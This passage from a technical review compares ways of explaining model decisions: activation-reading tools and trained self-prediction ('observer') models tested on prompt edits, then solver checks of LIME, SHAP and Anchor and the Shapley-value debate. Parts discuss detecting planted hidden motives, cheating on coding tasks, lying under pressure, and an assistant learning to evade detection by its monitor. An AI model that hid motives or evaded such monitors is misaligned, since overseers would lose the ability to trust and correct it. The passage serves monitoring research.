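Karvonen and colleagues used these measured effects to test Activation Oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, three tools that read activations. They turned each edit into a claim that it would change the frequency of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. They also filtered out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not recur.

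A language model then read the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a true claim receives a higher probability than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
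|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an Activation Oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. Results also didn't improve with more tool calls, more token positions, a second target model or a reasoning model, or when Claude Fable 5 optimized the prompts and settings overnight.

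The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but didn't say that one caused the other. An automated judge found an explicit causal statement in the natural language autoencoder's descriptions for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the conversation already showed. The predictor tended to treat the lack of a causal statement as a sign that the edit would have no effect. With the autoencoder's descriptions, the predictor's accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

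One failure came from a task about streaming channels. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as a default setting for another tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

The descriptions sometimes helped the predictor. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The descriptions did not mention this limitation, so the predictor correctly inferred that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not change its advice.

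In the auditing contest described earlier, an autoencoder helped to uncover a hidden motive that further training had planted, and the descriptions contained telltale material that was absent from the prompt. The causes that CHIVE finds are already in the prompt, where the predictor can read them, so the two results need not conflict. Karvonen and colleagues note several limits. They tested only tools that read activations, and did not let the predictor change activations or prompts, since that would amount to running the experiment. Nobody knows how high a score is possible under these rules. Anyone who can edit the prompt does not need the prediction, so the result matters mainly as a warning about cases where no edit would isolate the cause, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested had influenced a model.

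The researchers also question how much the autoencoder contributed to its best-known successes. They described four behaviors from the original study to older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses about the cause each time. For the case in which a model answered an English question in Russian, Opus 4.1 listed the actual cause, faulty training data, first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 listed it among its first three in 6 of 10. I find this only partly convincing, because the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and may have emphasized the relevant details.

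### Training on the results of the edits

Earlier training for faithful explanations relied mostly on hints. Karvonen and colleagues describe projects by Chua and colleagues (2025), Hase and Potts, and others that train a model to acknowledge a hint in its reasoning only when the hint mattered. They report that the skill carried over only to similar tasks, such as questions with a different style of hint. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) reports a gain of 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on a broader set of benchmark questions.

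CHIVE provides more varied training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own conversation, followed by a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims that Opus had investigated, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 that Qwen3.5-397B itself had investigated. The larger model's improvement therefore could not have come from copying a stronger model.

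On new claims, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. They also did so on conversations from Petri, an automated tool that puts models in risky situations, even though none of their training data came from Petri.

The models also improved on hints, which they had not been trained on. The question was whether removing the hint would change the answer, and in half the cases it would. These approximate accuracies follow from the published error rates:

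| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hints | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hints | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The larger model's accuracy understates what it learned. It ranked the cases fairly well but still answered "no" too often.

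A yes/no prediction is less useful than an explanation, because the user has to think of the possible cause first. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write full explanations, the results were mixed. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at attributing answers to hints rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus at 64%. Qwen3-8B learned to cite the hint whether or not it had affected the answer. It cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of cases where it had not, so the first figure alone would wrongly suggest that the training had worked.

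On other conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but made strong observers' predictions worse. The explanations had become specific and confident but were often wrong.

Training also changes the model, so answers collected beforehand may no longer describe it. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training Qwen3-8B on answers that agreed with its current behavior only part of the time. When at least 70% of the answers agreed, the model's explanations matched its current behavior better than its original behavior. At 60% or less, they matched neither well. Karvonen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by penalizing changes to the model's ordinary responses, which kept its behavior almost the same but did not improve its predictions.

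### A separate role for answering questions

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses the CHIVE procedure in a larger training program that adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer has the same weights as the assistant that talks to users, but it answers questions about the assistant in the third person, and the assistant never sees these answers. The observer is rewarded only for accuracy, whereas the assistant must also please users.

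In the first stage, the observer learned to predict the assistant's responses and to infer hidden instructions from them. In the second, reinforcement learning taught it to reason before answering questions, some of which came from the CHIVE procedure. The observer estimated how often a behavior would occur after an edit, and its reward depended on how close the estimate was to the measured rate.

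The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misbehavior that were not in its training: giving in to a user's opinion, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, inventing facts about itself or its actions, and letting irrelevant values influence numerical estimates.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training applied to the assistant | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
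| Another model reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

CHIVE contributed little to the top score, which the observer achieved by answering without reasoning. The first stage alone was enough to reach 0.904. When the observer did reason, the second stage raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as that of GLM-5.3, an outside model that only read the conversations.

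Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper presents as evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps. But both did much worse than the outside model in the table, which had no such training, so they may have scored poorly for reasons other than their different weights. The paper leaves open whether the observer reports internal states or has only learned to predict the assistant well.

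Training the observer unexpectedly made the assistant easier to monitor too. The score for asking the assistant directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers do not know whether the training changed the assistant's behavior, its activations or its ability to report on itself.

They tested only one model, with yes/no questions and as few as 40 examples of one behavior. They did not check the observer's free-form explanations. They also advise developers not to use the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to avoid detection.

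## Choosing between a neural and a symbolic explanation

Few studies have compared neural and symbolic explanations of the same target model. The closest comparisons use a solver to check explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor. These tools are not trained networks, but the results are relevant to amortized explainers, which often learn to produce the same kinds of scores.

### Solver checks of LIME, SHAP and Anchor

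Anchor looks for a rule of the form "if the input has these feature values, the model almost always makes this decision". Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested Anchor and LIME on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. They treated each explanation as a claim that the listed values guarantee the decision, and counted it as wrong if a solver found an input with the same values but a different decision.

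One of their models classifies animals. It has seven trees, one for each class, and each tree tests a single feature. The model picks the class with the highest score. For a pit viper, Anchor gave the rule that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same data set fits the rule, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The rule leaves out the tail, the only feature the amphibian tree tests.

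The solver's explanation is longer: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Any animal with these six values scores at least −0.0445 for "reptile" and at most −0.0537 for every other class, so the model always predicts "reptile" for such an animal.

Ignatiev, in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, reports the same check with SHAP included. The table gives the share of explanations that did not guarantee the decision:

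| Data | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| Online loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

The loans were probably easier because very short explanations were enough. The solver's explanations for them averaged 1.4 features, and Anchor's averaged 1.3. For German credit, the solver needed 9.0 features, but Anchor gave only 2.2.

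This test is strict, since one counterexample anywhere makes an explanation wrong. It also doesn't quite suit LIME and SHAP, which return scores rather than a set of features meant to be sufficient. To get a set from LIME, Ignatiev and colleagues had to specify how many features it should return.

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured how often Anchor's rules fail. They used small binarized neural networks, whose weights are all −1 or 1, because these translate exactly into logical formulas. A counting program estimated how many possible inputs fit each rule and what share of them received the predicted class. Anchor estimated this share at about 0.99, but the counted share was lower by an average of 0.13 for loans, 0.25 for reoffending and 0.34 for census income. The gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20 among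 inputs that differed from the input being explained in at most half of the features outside the rule.

Many of the inputs in these checks could not exist. A solver can refute an explanation by changing a man's status from "separated" to "married" while his family relationship stays "not in family". *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) dealt with this by extracting rules from the training data, such as which statuses go with which relationships, and ignoring counterexamples that broke them. The table shows the average share of correct explanations over 62 versions of 24 data sets:

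| Explainer | Neural networks, all inputs | Neural networks, possible inputs | Boosted trees, all inputs | Boosted trees, possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8.2% | 47.9% | 38.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP | 58.9% | 95.0% | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| Anchor | 6.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% |

So a large part of the apparent failure came from impossible inputs. The right-hand figures for each model may make the explanations look slightly better than they are, because a rule that fits all the training data can still exclude a rare but real person. The extracted rules were about 99% accurate on test data. SHAP also had an advantage because its explanation included every feature that pushed toward the decision, and a longer list is more likely to be sufficient. Most of the correct explanations from all three tools contained features that the solver could remove.

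No one appears to have published a solver check of an amortized explainer such as L2X or FastSHAP. It would be easy to do on a small target model, because the solver needs only the list of selected features, regardless of which method produced it. The closest recent result is Bassan and colleagues' solver check of two sampling methods.

### The dispute over Shapley values

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue that even exact Shapley values, which FastSHAP is trained to approximate, can mislead. They call a feature *relevant* to a decision if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise. They found that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value, and that a relevant one can have a value of zero.

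One of their examples has the same logic as the bank with two loan types, which approves a secured loan if the applicant has collateral and an unsecured loan if she has a clean record. If an applicant with a clean record but no collateral asks for a secured loan, the bank refuses. The only abductive explanation is "secured loan, no collateral", so her record is irrelevant. But if all kinds of applicant are equally common and *v*(*S*) is the average output given the known features, the Shapley values are −1/4 for the loan type, −3/8 for the missing collateral and +1/8 for the record.

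The +1/8 is calculated correctly. Someone who did not know the loan type would raise the estimated chance of approval from 1/2 to 3/4 on learning that the record was clean. But it is a poor explanation for this applicant, because the bank ignores the record when the loan is secured.

In that example, the irrelevant feature at least has the smallest score. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, give one where the order is wrong too. A model sorts inputs with three yes/no features into classes numbered 0 to 3. If the first feature is 1, the class is always 1. If it is 0, the other two features decide:

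| Second feature | Third feature | Class when the first feature is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

For the input (1, 0, 0), the first feature alone guarantees class 1. Yet applying the Shapley formula to the average class number gives −1/24 for the first feature, −4/24 for the second and −7/24 for the third. The two irrelevant features therefore get scores of larger magnitude than the feature that determines the class.

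This example depends on treating class numbers as quantities. If the classes were "cat", "dog", "horse" and "sheep", their average would be meaningless. It is more sensible to set the output to 1 when the model answers "class 1" and to 0 otherwise. The first feature then scores 1/2 and the other two correctly score zero.

That change does not answer the general objection. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes/no features from four upward, some model with a yes/no output gives an irrelevant feature a larger score than a relevant one. The proof does not show how often trained models behave this way. Huang and Marques-Silva describe the problems as "not at all uncommon", but their calculations treat all inputs as equally common, which real inputs are not.

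A defender of Shapley values can reply that relevance and average contribution are different things and need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva respond that an irrelevant feature is unimportant both for keeping the decision and for changing it, and they prove that the smallest changes that reverse a decision never include such a feature. Their argument is convincing for someone who wants the reason for one decision, but less so for a developer who wants to know how much a feature moves the output on average.

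Another reply is to change what the scores measure. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the values in *S* guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always scores zero. If adding it to a set produced a guarantee, the enlarged set would contain an abductive explanation that did not include the feature, so the original set would already have guaranteed the decision. A relevant feature always scores above zero, because removing it from an abductive explanation that contains it breaks the guarantee. At the bank with two loan types, the refused applicant's scores become 1/2 for the loan type, 1/2 for the collateral and 0 for the record.

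The drawback is computation, because checking whether a set of features guarantees the decision takes a solver query. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that any version of the Shapley value that respects relevance is unlikely to have a fast exact algorithm, even for some simple types of model whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly and exactly. An amortized explainer could in principle learn to predict these scores, using the solver only during training, but its outputs would again be estimates.

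SHAP, the usual tool, can also produce scores that differ from exact Shapley values. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared the two on models small enough to compute the exact values, the feature rankings almost never matched. Part of the difference could come from how each method averages over inputs. Even so, a builder who trains a network on SHAP's output should first check how far that output is from the intended scores.

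### Scores and reasons for the same applicant

For the original loan applicant, who has a steady income, collateral and a clean record, the two kinds of explanation do not conflict. When missing features count as "no", the Shapley values are 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for collateral and the clean record. The abductive explanations are {I, C} and {I, N}. All three features are relevant, and income, which appears in both explanations, has the highest score. The scores are the same if *v*(*S*) measures whether the set *S* guarantees the decision.

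However, the scores don't show whether she would still be approved if she lost her job, which she may want to know. Suppose a more generous bank approves anyone who has either a steady income or both collateral and a clean record. It would also approve this applicant, and her Shapley values would again be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. But the abductive explanations would be {I} and {C, N}. If she lost her job, the first bank would refuse her and the generous bank would not, and she could work this out from each bank's full list of abductive explanations.

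When a model has many features, there may be far too many reasons to list, and a set of scores then gives a more usable overview.

### What each kind of explanation offers

| | Proved reason | Extracted tree | Trained feature scorer | Activation verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The listed values secure the decision for every input in the chosen set | None for a single decision, but the user can measure fidelity | None, but the user can compare some scores with slow calculations | None, and many single claims lack support |
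| Time per explanation | From milliseconds for small tables to hours for image networks | Almost none once the tree exists | One forward pass, after minutes or hours of training | As long as it takes to generate the text |
| Size of target model | Up to about 17 million weights so far | Any size, though fidelity may be low | Any model that can answer enough queries | Large language models |
| Access needed | All the weights, in a form a solver can handle | Usually inputs and outputs | Usually inputs and outputs | Activations |
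| Readability | Good for tables, poor for images | Good while the tree is small | A ranking or a heat map | Ordinary sentences |
| Claims about internal steps | None | Usually none | None | Yes, but each needs its own test |

A solver that proves its explanations correct can be faster than a heuristic tool on small networks. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* timed both kinds of tool on binarized networks with at most 64 units in a layer. The solver took 0.2 seconds on average to find an abductive explanation, compared with 11 seconds for Anchor, 16 for LIME and 183 for SHAP. On boosted trees, SHAP was faster, taking 0.006 seconds compared with the solver's 0.08. The solver loses its advantage as networks grow, because its search becomes much harder while a heuristic tool mainly needs more time for each query.

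The last row of the table matters to anyone who wants to know how the model works inside. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that tools such as LIME and SHAP explain a decision by the importance of its inputs, not by the mechanism that computes the answer. Verbalizers describe internal states, but no published study appears to compare their descriptions with a symbolic tool's output on the same model. Hardly any models are suitable for both, because verbalizers describe language models, which solvers cannot yet handle.

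### Letting one tool propose and another check

A user can combine the two kinds. A fast method can propose an explanation, and a solver or an experiment can test it. The fast method does not need to be reliable, because the user accepts only explanations that pass the test.

Ignatiev and colleagues built an early version of this for boosted trees:

1. Take the features that LIME or Anchor proposes, and ask the solver whether they guarantee the decision.
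2. If they do, try to remove each one, and keep only those that the guarantee needs.
3. If they do not, go back to the full input. Try to remove the features outside the proposal first, and the proposed ones last.

For the pit viper, the repaired explanation kept "no milk" and "no fins" from Anchor's rule and replaced the rest. A repaired explanation always guarantees the decision, and no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee, but it may not be the correct explanation closest to the original. On four of the five data sets, checking took under 0.2 seconds and repairing took under half a second. On German credit, which has 21 features, checking took 1.3 seconds and repairing took 8.3 seconds.

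A trained feature scorer could replace LIME or Anchor. Its scores would set the order in which the solver removes features. De Palma and colleagues found that a better order can halve the length of an image explanation. A bad score would make the explanation longer but could not make it false. The 2026 tool ViTaX already works in a similar way, quickly ranking the pixels before applying formal verification.

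Another way to combine the two is to build the target model from neural and symbolic parts. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives the example of a system that compares two handwritten binary numbers. A network reads each digit separately, and a written rule compares the results. The system answers "no" when asked whether 000 is greater than 101. The leading digits, 0 and 1, are enough to justify that answer under the rule. The solver therefore only has to explain how the network read those two digit images and can ignore the other four.

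For language models, researchers have to check explanations with experiments instead of a solver. In CHIVE, a 2026 system, one language model proposes causes for another's behavior, and these causes are tested by editing prompts. In the case of the English speaker answered in Russian, the verbalizer's descriptions likewise suggested a cause, and the researchers then found the faulty training examples. These checks are weaker than proofs, because an edit tested on 30 responses in one conversation might have a different effect in another.

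Checking a proposed explanation cannot reveal others that the proposer missed. When a solver confirms {I, C} for the loan applicant, it does not test {I, N}. Users who need every reason have to ask the solver to search for more, while users of CHIVE can test only proposed causes.

### Three cases

A bank with full access to its boosted-tree model or small network for tabular data should use a symbolic tool. The tool's proofs take seconds at most and cover inputs that nobody sampled. The bank should add rules that exclude impossible applicants and check by hand that the rules are true. On census data, adding such rules shortened the average explanation of a binarized network from 7.5 features to 3.0.

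A contrastive explanation is usually more useful to a refused applicant. For an applicant with a steady income, no collateral and a past default, the abductive explanation is that the missing collateral and the default together guarantee refusal. The contrastive explanations are {C} and {N}, meaning that either collateral or a clean record would have been enough for approval.

The bank would gain little from training a neural explainer. Its 12 features form only 4,096 subsets, so it can calculate exact Shapley values if it wants scores and is willing to replace missing features with fixed values. An outside auditor who can only submit applications cannot use a solver on the model, so the auditor's best option is to extract a tree and measure its fidelity on realistic applicants, without claiming a guarantee for any individual applicant.

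For a modern image classifier, a heat map is the practical choice. GradCAM is a reasonable default when the user has access to the network's internals. A trained scorer such as FastSHAP makes sense when the user needs Shapley values for many images or can only query the model. Before relying on either method, the user should train a copy of the classifier to depend on a known feature and check whether the heat map highlights that feature.

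A proof is worth the computation when the question is narrow and a mistake would be dangerous, for example when a network must not mistake a stop sign for a "60 kph" sign. For everyday use, the long lists of pixels in these explanations are too hard to interpret. The network also has to be small enough for the verifier to handle, so a team that expects to need proofs should plan for them before training.

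No symbolic tool can prove why a large language model gave an answer. If the suspected cause is in the prompt, the most direct test is to edit the prompt, collect many new responses and count how often the behavior changes. The model's own explanation, or a strong language model that reads the conversation, can suggest what to edit. Adding an activation tool did not improve predictions about such edits in tests by Karvonen and colleagues, so there is little reason to start with one.

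A verbalizer is more useful when the suspected cause is not in the prompt, such as a motive from earlier training or an unspoken belief that the conversation is a test. In these cases it may be the only source of ideas. The investigator should then look for independent evidence, for example in the training data or in the effect of changing the activation. Without it, the investigator should treat the description as a lead and not report it as the model's reason.
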